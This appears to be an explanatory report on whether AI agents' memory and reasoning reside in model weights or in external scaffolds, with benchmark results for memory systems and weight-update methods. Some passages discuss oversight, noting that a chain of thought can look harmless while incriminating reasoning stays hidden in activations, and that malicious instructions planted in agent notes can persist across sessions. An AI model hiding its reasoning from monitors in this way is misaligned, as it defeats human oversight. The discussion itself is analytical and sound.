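# Will advanced AI cognition live in model weights or in external scaffolds and state?

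## What does it mean for an AI's thinking to be in its weights or outside them?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots and coding agents combine such a network with ordinary software that calls it, and both parts contribute to remembering and reasoning. Some of the system's knowledge is stored in the network's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The rest is stored in text, files and databases that the software keeps. Researchers disagree about which part will do more of the remembering and reasoning as AI becomes more capable.

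### How a model produces text

The numbers in the network are its weights. Developers set them by training and usually leave them alone after release. When someone sends the model a text, software first cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with an integer that points to an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The network turns every integer into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to transform the vectors and to mix in information from earlier tokens. From the final vector the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

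P(next token | all tokens so far; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the basic procedure, a 500-token answer takes 500 runs, and none of them changes θ.

The vectors inside the network, called activations or hidden states, carry whatever thinking happens within a single run. For each token, a layer computes a "key" and a "value". When a later token arrives, the layer compares that token's "query" with all the earlier keys and takes a weighted average of the corresponding values. The keys and values of old tokens stay the same as new tokens arrive, so the software stores them in what is called the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

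A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can attend to at once. The window has to fit the model's output as well as its input, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

Part of that output may be a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones during one run. A late layer's result can get back to the first layer only as a token that the model writes and then reads. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory, and argue that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it. The amount of reasoning that fits into the vectors before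 a model needs to write is changing. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent gains in solving problems without written steps already cast doubt on the future of monitoring models by reading their chains of thought.

### The software around the model

Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold or harness. In Codex, for example, the harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The model only produces text throughout, and any access to the disk goes through the harness.

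The weights retain nothing between calls, so the harness must resupply anything from earlier calls that the model should take into account. Anthropic engineers, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, said that in long jobs "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". They addressed this by having one agent set up the working environment and another make progress in stages, leaving material for the next session.

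External memory consists of notes, files, databases or stored vectors that persist between calls. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes one version, a directory of files that its model Claude can create, read, update and delete across conversations. Retrieval means finding the right item in external memory and placing it in the context window. In a common method, software converts each stored passage and the current question into vectors, then fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

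Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, give this arrangement a compact form. At step *t* the agent takes an action

*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*)

where *o*ₜ is what the agent observes, *Q* is the task, and *m*ₜ is what retrieval has fetched from a memory store *M*ₜ. The symbol π stands for the policy, in practice the model with its weights. After the action, one operation selects useful material from what has just happened and another merges it into the store, perhaps dropping duplicates or settling contradictions, which yields *M*ₜ₊₁.

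In-context learning happens when the store grows and the agent behaves differently because new material reaches its context window, while the weights stay the same. In-weight learning changes π itself, either by altering the existing weights or by training a small set of added weights called an adapter.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish agent memory from the older retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks things up in a reference collection that other people maintain. Agent memory accumulates from the agent's own work. They admit that the distinction is less clear now that retrieval systems update themselves too.

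### One week of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on a Monday to make an invoicing program handle several currencies, and the job takes a week.

The agent's knowledge of English and Python is in its weights, and so is its general knowledge of how programs handle money. It learned all of this in training, before the job began. Every other customer's agent runs on the same weights, and nothing that happens during the week changes them.

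The file that the agent has open exists in several places. The original is on the disk, the harness has read a copy into the context window, and the network has computed keys and values from that copy and stored them in the KV cache. If the developer edits the file by hand, the copy in the context window doesn't change, so the agent keeps working from the old text until the harness reads the file again.

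The plan is text, which in Codex the model submits through a built-in planning tool as a list of steps and an explanation. The harness keeps both in the conversation history, but a plan that has to outlast the session must be saved to a file.

A coding agent spends an hour on failing tests before it finds that the program rounds each line of an invoice when it should round only the total. It saves a note about this in its memory directory. When a later session starts, the harness loads the note and the agent avoids the mistake. The lesson is stored only in the note, not in the model's weights, so without the note the agent may well spend another hour on the same fault.

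Besides facts, an agent can accumulate tools and rules outside its weights. On Wednesday the agent writes a script that checks totals in every currency, and on Thursday it adds a rule to its instructions that the script must be run before each change. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of how AI systems keep learning, would class the script as a skill and the rule as a protocol. They list three things a harness can carry: memory, skills and protocols. They say research on continual learning used to assume that ability accumulates in the weights, and has since widened to include the harness.

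By Friday the conversation has almost filled the context window, so the harness has to shorten it. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a plain-language summary, which replaced the history. The later version that Bolin describes replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted and preserves "the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Both versions keep the result outside the weights. The developer can read the summary but not the encrypted item.

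### Two distinctions

The change in Codex shows that whether an AI's thinking is inside or outside its weights is a separate question from whether people can read it. All four combinations of location and readability exist, but the two questions are easy to confuse because the most familiar examples are unreadable weights and readable notes.

| | People can read it | People cannot read it directly |
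|---|---|---|
| **Inside:** the weights hold it or compute it | The chain of thought, as the model writes it | Skill in English and Python; the vectors at work during a run |
| **Outside:** software stores it between calls | The program's files, the saved plan, the note about rounding | A saved KV cache, the vectors in a search index, the encrypted item in Codex |

A model's written reasoning is in the top left cell even though the text sits in the context window, and so is stored outside the weights. It belongs in the top row because the weights compute every step and no outside program supplies the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that when developers reward a model only for its final answers, training shapes the chain of thought largely as it shapes activations, only through its contribution to a good result. So written reasoning is, in a sense, an internal process that runs through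 words.

People often forget the bottom right cell. A search index holds thousands of vectors that a person can't interpret, although the original passages are usually stored with them. A saved KV cache may be stored without the original text.

Published taxonomies draw the lines differently. Hu and colleagues divide memory into token-level, parametric and latent forms, and define token-level units as both externally accessible and open to inspection. The encrypted item in Codex is externally accessible but can't be inspected, so it doesn't fit that definition. The KV cache is even harder to classify. *MemDefrag* (2026) counts it as latent memory, separate from text and weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) treats it as the physical form of working memory, while *Learning to Remember* (2026) puts it under parametric memory, alongside methods for editing weights. For this report's purposes, the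 cache is outside the weights, because erasing it leaves them unchanged.

Whether reasoning is readable depends on who is reading. Codex passes the user a summary of the model's reasoning along with an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so OpenAI can read reasoning that its customer can't. Legible text may also leave out what matters. Korbak and colleagues say that a chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating part of the reasoning stays in the activations.

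### Where the system ends

If a note on a disk can hold a lesson for an AI, is the note part of the AI? In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott links this question to an older puzzle in philosophy. In their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with a very poor memory who writes everything he learns in a notebook. Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. The usual worry is that this argument has no natural stopping point and could make the whole internet part of his mind too.

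Trott answers this by asking which components produced a particular piece of behaviour. For the rounding fault, these would be the weights, the note and the code that loaded it, but not most of the disk. Asking this also helps avoid crediting the wrong component. A model with a calculator may be reliable at arithmetic when the model alone is not, so a buyer who hears only that "the model" can do sums would not know that it needs the calculator.

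The division also shifts over time. Hu and colleagues observe that reasoning and tool use once depended largely on scaffolds but have moved into the weights through further training, while other abilities still depend on outside software. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, harnesses are built on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

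### The dispute

How thinking will be divided between weights and external state in much more advanced systems is disputed, as a short exchange from 2023 shows. Connor Leahy, who led the AI company Conjecture, posted a talk summary on the AI Alignment Forum titled *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (Leahy, 2023). It criticised mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by studying its internal computations. Leahy argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems would learn as they go and would "externalize massive parts of their cognition into the environment". Understanding such a system would require a model of its surroundings as well as its network.

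In the discussion under *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, one commenter took thinking outside the weights to mean that a network might use an external scratchpad as memory, start a copy of itself for a subtask, or rely on scaffolding. The commenter doubted that an AGI would do so, because the delay in moving data in and out of the model would be a serious obstacle to storing it elsewhere. The commenter also argued that an AGI would gain more by modifying itself to become more intelligent than by "factored cognition" (splitting a problem into pieces for separate calls). The commenter made an exception for an AGI that people had confined.

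Leahy strongly disagreed. He replied that "AGI isn't magic" and added, "But this is a crux and I might be wrong of course" (the reply also appears in *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*). A crux is a point in a larger disagreement where changing your mind would give you reason to change your mind about the rest. Neither Leahy nor the commenter gave figures. The commenter's two reasons are independent, since self-modification could be the better option even if the delay is tolerable, and the delay could be intolerable even if self-modification is not the better option.

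The answer matters for oversight because people can use ordinary software to search, log and delete plans and lessons that a system keeps as text outside its weights. If the system stores them as altered weights or vectors instead, overseers have to infer them from its behaviour or with tools that interpret its internal numbers.

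## How do systems with fixed weights learn and remember?

The invoicing agent stopped repeating its rounding mistake because the harness loaded a note, while its weights stayed the same from Monday to Friday. Systems that learn this way go through a cycle of recording what happened, writing down a lesson, storing it where a search can find it, retrieving it when it is relevant, and later correcting or deleting it. A system that stores a lot may still learn little, because a lesson can get lost at any of these steps.

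### The cycle of an external memory

Spark, a commercial memory service for agents, is a convenient example. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes it in detail. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark.

While the agent works, the harness keeps the conversation, the tool calls and their results. If the agent tries to save a lesson before the task is over, the harness doesn't commit it, because nobody knows yet whether the agent was right. Afterwards, the same model gets an extra turn to read the finished conversation and some feedback, and it writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". For the rounding fault, the rule might be, "When an invoice total is a cent out, check whether the program rounds each line before adding."

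Spark files each rule under a title and a question that a future agent might ask during a job, such as "why is the total off by a cent?" The search relies mainly on that question. Automatic filters reject malicious or useless entries. If a rule restates an older one, Spark adds it to the older entry as further evidence.

The agent has to call a search tool to retrieve a rule. The harness prompts it to do so once, at the start of the conversation, and after that the agent decides whether to search. The search adds any rule it finds to the context window as text, which the model may follow, misread or ignore. After the task, the agent reports which rules helped, and this affects their rank in later searches. Background programs prune old entries and reconcile contradictory ones.

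Removing information from external memory is harder than it seems. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey that also argues for learning through external memory, distinguishes between marking a fact as out of date, lowering its rank, and erasing it. For example, a company's old tax number is out of date, but an agent still needs it to understand last year's invoices. Erasing a record also doesn't erase any summary the system has already built from it.

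### Logs, summaries, code and graphs

The simplest store is a raw log of everything the agent saw and did. It keeps the circumstances of each event, which matters when someone later wants to know why the agent believes something. But the log is long, and most of it is irrelevant to the current problem.

A written summary or rule is shorter than a log of what happened and applies to more cases, but it leaves out circumstances. If a bug disappears after an agent restarts the server, the agent may record that restarting fixes such bugs, even if the timing was a coincidence. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* cites work in which a model repeatedly rewrote its own memories, which made them more useful at first but less useful later. Plain logs could compete with systems that kept condensing their memories. The survey therefore recommends that summaries keep links to the episodes behind them.

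Agents can also store skills as code. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs that have worked and builds new ones out of them. A stored program does the same thing every time it runs, which a written instruction can't guarantee, but it may stop working when a tool or interface changes.

Structured stores such as graphs record how entries relate. For example, a dated link might connect a customer entry to a currency entry, so a search that finds the customer can follow the link to retrieve the currency and when it applied.

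### When the context window fills

A single long job can outgrow the context window before the agent has saved anything. The harness then compacts the conversation, often by having the model summarize it, as the early version of Codex did. In other designs, the model condenses its work each time it reaches a subgoal, or has tools to delete and compress context.

The agent loses whatever the summary omits unless the harness also kept the original. Tablan and colleagues cite a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some constraints on behaviour. Losing a constraint is more worrying than losing a fact. If a developer told the agent on Monday never to touch the tax tables, it may carry on confidently on Friday without that instruction, and its output may not show that the instruction is missing.

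### A test with bank customers

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on the banking part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent starts with no rules and has to find them in about 700 policy documents. It succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. Leading models solve about a quarter of the tasks on a single try, and the best reach about 40% even with the relevant documents in the prompt.

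Each version of the agent tried all 97 tasks four times. The baseline could search the policy documents but kept nothing between tries. A second version kept a memory and was told after each try only whether it had succeeded. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Each version tried every task once before repeating any.

With Mistral Large, the baseline's success rate on a single try was 0.064. The agent that learned only from success and failure reached 0.103, and the agent that received corrections reached 0.170, about 2.6 times the baseline. Of the 84 tasks the baseline never solved, the agent that received corrections solved 22 at least once, and the agent that learned only from success and failure solved 5. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 0.248 to 0.397 with corrections, so the benefit isn't confined to weak models.

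Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent had not simply written down the answers, because the store holds general rules, the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and the agent must recognise when a rule applies. They also had Claude and Mistral Large use each other's stores. Mistral Large's score rose to 0.289 with Claude's store, higher than with its own, and Claude's score rose to 0.314 with Mistral Large's.

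These replies show that the notes are more than a list of answers, but they don't show learning that carries over to new problems, because the second model faced the same 97 tasks that had produced the notes. In the first round, lessons about one task gave little help with the next. The agents with memory did about as well as the baseline on that round, even though the store held lessons from most of the other tasks by late in the round. Tablan and colleagues say the likely reason is that each banking task depends on its own rule.

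Retention was also imperfect. After solving a task, the agent that received corrections solved it again on the next try 65% of the time, compared with 88% for the agent that learned from success and failure alone. Each version ran only once, and the feedback was always correct, unlike feedback from real customers.

### Fetching a few lessons or reading them all

Spark's agent reads a few rules at a time. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) instead keeps a growing playbook and gives the model all of it with every question. If each task adds at most *B* tokens, the playbook may have grown by *N* × *B* tokens after *N* tasks. Because the model rereads the playbook every time, the total number of tokens read grows roughly with *N*². A system that fetches at most *K* entries gives the model no more than *K* × *B* tokens of memory per question, however much it has stored.

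*Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) describes GraphMemory, a graph built on this principle. Each node holds a lesson, and weighted links join lessons that are useful together. For a new question, the model reads an index of short keys and picks a few starting nodes. Ordinary code then follows the most useful links outward until it reaches a fixed limit. The model answers using only the lessons this search found, reviews the result, and marks the links it used as helpful, harmful or neutral. Finally, it adds or revises lessons and links. The index still grows with every lesson, but much more slowly than a full playbook.

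The table compares the accuracy of GraphMemory and ACE on two financial reasoning tasks, FORMULA and FINER, using test questions that neither system had seen while building its memory.

| Task and model | Empty memory | GraphMemory | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORMULA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 81% | 85% |
| FORMULA, Qwen3.8-27B | 67–69% | 84% | 83% |
| FINER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| FINER, Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 77% | ran out of hardware memory |

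GraphMemory needed 81–85% fewer tokens to build its memory, which makes it much cheaper. Its accuracy is less impressive. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on FINER, its final accuracy was the same as its starting accuracy, and with Qwen it beat ACE by only three questions out of 200. Still, on FORMULA both methods improved a frozen model by at least 11 points on questions it had not seen before. The banking test could not show this kind of improvement.

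### Does experience help with later tasks?

Even a perfect memory can't help with a sequence of tasks that have nothing in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses sequences designed so that partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks can be reused in later ones, and compares them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee this. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning, and draw on existing test sets such as BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro for code and BrowseComp+ for research. An agent works through a sequence while its memory fills, repeats it with the memory frozen, and then attempts tasks outside the sequence.

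Shu and colleagues found that reusable sequences distinguished good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than ordinary sequences, which barely distinguished them. On ordinary sequences and outside tasks, memory often brought only small gains and sometimes made the agent worse. This happened even though they also tested their own design, MemProbe, which stores interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experiences.

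Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, give figures for a similar question. In one of their six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and halfway through someone reorganises the database, so that some of what the agent has learned is now wrong. They run each system twice, with and without its accumulated experience, and calculate

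gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A gain of 25% means that experience closed a quarter of the gap between the system's unaided score and a perfect one.

| What the system keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| A history that the harness compacts (Claude Code, Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| A notepad that the model rewrites | 18.2% | 7.8% |
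| Extracted memories, fetched by similarity (Mem0) | not tested | 20.2% |
| A playbook (ACE) | not tested | 8.6% |

Keeping the full history in the context window matched or beat every dedicated memory system. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to stale beliefs and false generalisations in the stored notes. The margins of error are wide, though, and Mem0 tied with the full history. The test sequences also contain only tens of problems. An agent that works for months can't fit its full history in the window, so it has to use one of the options in the other rows.

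*SCLATE* (2026) reports more encouraging results for memory. Across ten models and 346 rounds of tasks, every memory set-up beat the same harness with no memory. But adding a separate memory system to a harness that already kept its own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

### How external memory fails

When facts change, the old ones stay in the memory store. If a developer mentions that the company has closed its German office, a stored note about German tax on its invoices may now be wrong, although nobody has said so. *STALE* (2026) tested 400 indirect conflicts like this. Models could recognise that a memory was out of date and still act on it, especially when the user's question assumed the old fact was still true.

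Putting the newest entry first is only a partial remedy. In *StaleBench* (2026), two memory set-ups returned the same top result for every question, yet answer accuracy differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another when the entries carried no visible dates. The difference came from older, contradictory entries further down the results. Withdrawing old entries works better. *TEPA* (2026) found that stores that only add entries got worse when facts reversed, while a store that revoked superseded entries maintained its performance.

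A growing memory store can cause problems even when its entries don't contradict each other, because similar entries compete for the few places in the search results. A lesson may stay on disk but never be retrieved again, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* calls functional forgetting. In the survey's own test, Mem0 processed a growing number of training dialogues and then answered the same 50 questions. Its memory raised the score by 7.1 points after 64 dialogues, but lowered it by 10.4 points after 128 and by 13.9 after 256. The store hadn't run out of room, since its text levelled off at less than half the limit. The test covered only one memory system and one set of questions, but it shows that more experience can leave an agent worse off than having none.

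*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in code repair, where instructions learned from one family of tasks hurt performance on others. Restricting each memory search to the matching family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 in a controlled comparison. Across 27 further runs, the restricted memory scored 0.063 higher than a shared one and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory did slightly worse than never updating.

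Better search can't fix everything, because the model may not use what the search finds. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) counted 55 difficult episodes in which the agent had the correct, current value in front of it. The agent acted on that value in 30 of them, and better retrieval hardly changed the proportion. Similar facts are particularly difficult. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), a system that always received the right evidence still got about one question in ten wrong when competing facts resembled each other. Users may not notice these failures, because an agent can keep answering fluently while its memory becomes less precise. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) compares this gradual decline to human ageing.

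Giving the model everything instead of using retrieval also has a limit, because models use information less reliably as the context grows. Their reliability also depends on where the information appears in the text. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, cite a finding that effective use of context levels off at about 20,000 tokens, even in models built for 128,000. In the tests by Farhat and colleagues, ACE improved quickly, then stalled or declined as its playbook approached 80,000 tokens. Full histories worked well in *Continual Learning Bench*, which suggests that the useful length depends heavily on the model and the task, so neither figure is a general limit.

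### Is a note the same as a memory?

Xu and colleagues think these troubles are symptoms of a deeper problem. In their view, an agent that keeps notes is like a person who has to look up a lesson in a diary to benefit from it, rather than one who has absorbed the lesson and can use it anywhere. However many notes the agent collects, it starts every session from the same weights, so it remains a novice.

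Part of this is true by definition, because taking away the notes also takes away the ability they gave. The more interesting claim is that notes are an inefficient way to learn how things combine, and the paper offers a theorem to support it.

Imagine a company with 100 billing rules, any two of which can interact in a way peculiar to the company. There are 4,950 pairs. An agent stores worked examples of *n* of these pairs and answers those correctly. On the remaining pairs it must reason from the examples it retrieves, and suppose its accuracy there never exceeds *a*. With *N* pairs in all, its overall accuracy is at most

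*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × *a*

If *a* is 60% and the company wants 90%, the agent needs examples of three quarters of the pairs, or about 3,713. This number grows with the square of the number of rules. A learner that adjusts its weights could instead find the general principle behind the interactions. The number of examples it needs depends on how complex that principle is, and it could need far fewer if the principle is simple.

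If the model can work out the principle from a few examples in its context, *a* reaches the target and the theorem no longer shows a difference between the two methods. Xu and colleagues accept that longer windows and better prompting can raise *a*, and that a rule written in a note can generalise perfectly well once the model reads it. The point about rules matters because Spark and GraphMemory mostly store rules and strategies, whereas the theorem counts worked examples. The theorem also idealises the other method by assuming a learner suited to the principle, and fine-tuning a large language model may not be one.

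Their experimental evidence is mixed. They cite one comparison in which agents did better with reflections stored in weights than in text, and the margin grew on unfamiliar types of question. But they also cite work that found similar results for fine-tuning and for examples in the context. They ran no test of their own on a leading model with equal compute. They also warn that a malicious instruction that gets into the notes can affect later sessions, though they add that training on those notes could carry it into the weights.

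*Memory-Centric Continual Learning* takes the other side, arguing that an agent has learned if its experience makes it outperform the same agent after a reset, wherever that experience is stored. The survey also proposes that agents learn from results what to write, merge and forget. People can correct or delete a single external record without retraining the model. The survey still recommends moving stable, frequently used skills into weights and keeping changing facts outside. Xu and colleagues recommend much the same division, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much notes can do before training becomes worthwhile.

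The experiments support the survey's basic claim. Agents with fixed weights improved through feedback in the banking test and on new questions in the FORMULA test. But *AGENTCL* and the survey's own Mem0 test show that such gains are often small outside closely related tasks and can reverse as experience accumulates. The survey's proposed law for how performance scales with experience, storage and computation remains mostly a hypothesis, and many of its curves are illustrations with invented values.

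None of these results tests the theorem. The banking, GraphMemory, *AGENTCL* and *Continual Learning Bench* experiments all lack an agent that updates its weights. Xu and colleagues propose a test in which an agent encounters concepts one at a time over many sessions and then answers questions that combine them. They would compare four versions of the same model on equal budgets: one retrieves past episodes, one retrieves written rules, one trains its weights on the experience, and one does both retrieval and training. If the versions with fixed weights consistently matched the others in some field, Xu and colleagues would give up their claim about performance in that field.

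## How can a model keep learning in its weights after release?

The agents in those experiments began every session with the weights they had at release. To put a lesson into the weights, someone has to retrain at least part of the network. The agent then doesn't need to look the lesson up in a store or use context on it. But retraining can damage the agent's older abilities, because they depend on the same weights.

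### What an update does

During training, software compares the model's output with a target and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The software then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

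new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The loss is the squared difference between output and target. Task A is to turn 1 into 2, which needs *w* = 2. Task B is to turn 2 into 2, which needs *w* = 1. The model has learned task A and now trains on task B alone, with a learning rate of η = 0.1. The first gradient is 8, so *w* falls by 0.8.

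| | *w* | Loss on task A | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| After two updates | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

The updates don't account for task A, so they ruin the model's performance on task A while improving it on task B. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it happens to a whole network.

Training on both tasks together would settle at *w* = 1.2, which solves neither exactly. Adding a second weight that subtracts 2 from the output, and is active only during task B, would let *w* stay at 2 and solve both. Many remedies for forgetting resemble one of these, either training on old material alongside the new or putting the new material into weights that old tasks don't use. Elastic weight consolidation instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. A real network has billions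 of weights, so there is often a setting that serves both old and new tasks, but training on the new material alone does nothing to favour it.

The damage is easy to cause in language models. Hou and colleagues cite a study of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which continued fine-tuning harmed domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with more harm to the larger models. They also cite evidence that some of the lost knowledge is still in the network but the model has stopped applying it to the task. Freezing the lowest layers during training largely prevents this problem.

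### Retraining, adapters and sparse updates

The main ways to update a released model differ in which weights they change, when they change them and what they learn from.

| Method | What changes | When | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | All or most weights | Between releases | New text, examples or rewards |
| LoRA adapter | Small added matrices | When someone has data for a task | Examples or rewards for that task |
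| Sparse memory finetuning | A few slots in special layers | When new facts arrive | Text that contains the facts |
| Test-time training | Some weights in some layers | While the model reads | The next token in the text |
| Sleep framework | Blocks on different schedules, plus newly unlocked weights | While the model reads and in pauses | The text, then material that the model generates |

Periodic retraining is the most familiar method. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe in which developers raise the learning rate again and mix a small amount of the original training data into the new data. Models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned new collections of text this way with almost no loss of performance on the old text. Retraining suits knowledge that every user needs, but it is a clumsy way to teach a model about a rounding error in one company's invoicing program.

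Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is much lighter. Take a layer with a matrix *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* (4,096 by 64) and *A* (64 by 4,096), so that for an input *x* the layer computes

*Wx* + *BAx*

The two matrices have about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the original. Removing this adapter restores the old model exactly, but while it is active, it affects everything that passes through the layer, so old abilities can suffer. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Language Models Need Sleep* that repeated rounds of such updates often lead to catastrophic forgetting.

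Developers can avoid this interference by training a separate adapter for each task, but then something has to choose the right one. Behrouz and colleagues describe systems that select adapters to suit each input, and a method called Parametric RAG that gives every document its own adapter. These systems still depend on retrieval, but they retrieve weights instead of text.

Sparse memory finetuning changes even less of the network. It uses models with memory layers, which contain a large table of slots, only a few of which are active for any given input. Each update changes only the slots that are active often for the new material and rarely for other material. Software selects them with TF-IDF, a scoring formula from text search that picks out words distinctive of a document. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), this method gave a better balance of learning and forgetting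 than LoRA or training the whole network.

A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to models that had already finished pre-training. The sparse updates taught them facts quickly with little forgetting. Training the whole network taught them less and badly damaged their performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But both papers mostly tested factual questions, so they provide much less evidence about learning skills. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that retrieval already handles factual questions well.

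### Learning while reading

Text supplies its own training targets, because each token is the correct prediction from the text before it. Test-time training uses these targets to update a model's weights while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer whose attention reaches back only about 8,000 tokens. After about every 1,000 tokens, the software measures how well the model predicted them and takes one gradient step. The updated weights can then retain information from text that has left the attention window.

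Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer and an MLP, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Tandon and colleagues update only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. They also give each of those blocks a second MLP that never changes, to preserve knowledge from pre-training.

A model that predicts well with fixed weights isn't necessarily a good starting point for further updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore train in two loops. The inner loop updates the model as it reads a training text, just as it will after release. The outer loop adjusts the initial weights so that the model predicts well as it makes these updates. In a small demonstration with attention removed, updating an ordinarily trained model barely helped, but a model trained with both loops did almost as well as one with full attention.

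The benefit depends on the weight updates rather than the altered design. When a 760-million-parameter version read 8,000 tokens, its average loss was 2.825 without updates and 2.805 with them, compared with 2.827 for an ordinary transformer. With 3 billion parameters, the updating model kept its advantage up to 128,000 tokens, and its processing time per token stayed constant as the context grew. Training it was slower on short texts.

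Tandon and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapted existing ones by letting the last matrix of each selected MLP change during reading. They train these weights to associate each token with the tokens after it. Many earlier methods trained the changing weights to reproduce the current token, which doesn't directly help with prediction. If a text mentions "account code 4471" and later repeats "account code", it helps to have stored the number that followed. Feng and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, their approach raises the score of the correct next token and leaves the scores of other tokens almost unchanged.

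Two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base received the same extra training, one with the new mechanism and one without, and were tested on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. The copy with the mechanism scored 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3% for the other, and 43.9% at 256,000 tokens, compared with 41.7%. At 4,000 tokens it scored slightly lower, 96.1% compared with 96.6%. The mechanism also improved models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Later work is still revising the training target. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), for example, uses the network's own internal vector for the next position.

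When a document ends, Feng and colleagues' software resets the changed weights to their original values, so that what the model learned from one text doesn't affect how it handles the next. The model does learn in its weights, but the learning lasts no longer than the contents of a context window. A coding agent that learned about the rounding fault this way on Monday would forget it by Tuesday unless the software saved the altered weights.

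### When a model writes its own training data

A more lasting method is to fine-tune the model on a text and keep the updated weights, but plain fine-tuning on a single text achieves little. In a test reported by Behrouz and colleagues, a model answered questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, without seeing the passages. It got 31.9% right before fine-tuning and 33.4% after fine-tuning on the relevant passage.

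SEAL, a system that Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model write its own training material instead. The model reads a passage and writes new text based on it, called a self-edit. Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy. If the copy does better, the model receives a reward, and with repetition it learns to write more effective self-edits. In Behrouz and colleagues' comparison, SEAL reached 46.7% on single passages. When one training run covered 200 passages, SEAL reached 43.2%, compared with 32.0% for plain fine-tuning.

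This is self-modification in a limited sense. The model writes the material that changes its weights, but people choose the passages, the questions used to test whether a copy has improved, the fine-tuning method and the number of attempts. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold also modifies itself, but without changing its weights. Repeated self-edits can cause catastrophic forgetting, and Behrouz and colleagues designed their sleep framework partly to prevent that.

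### Google's sleep framework

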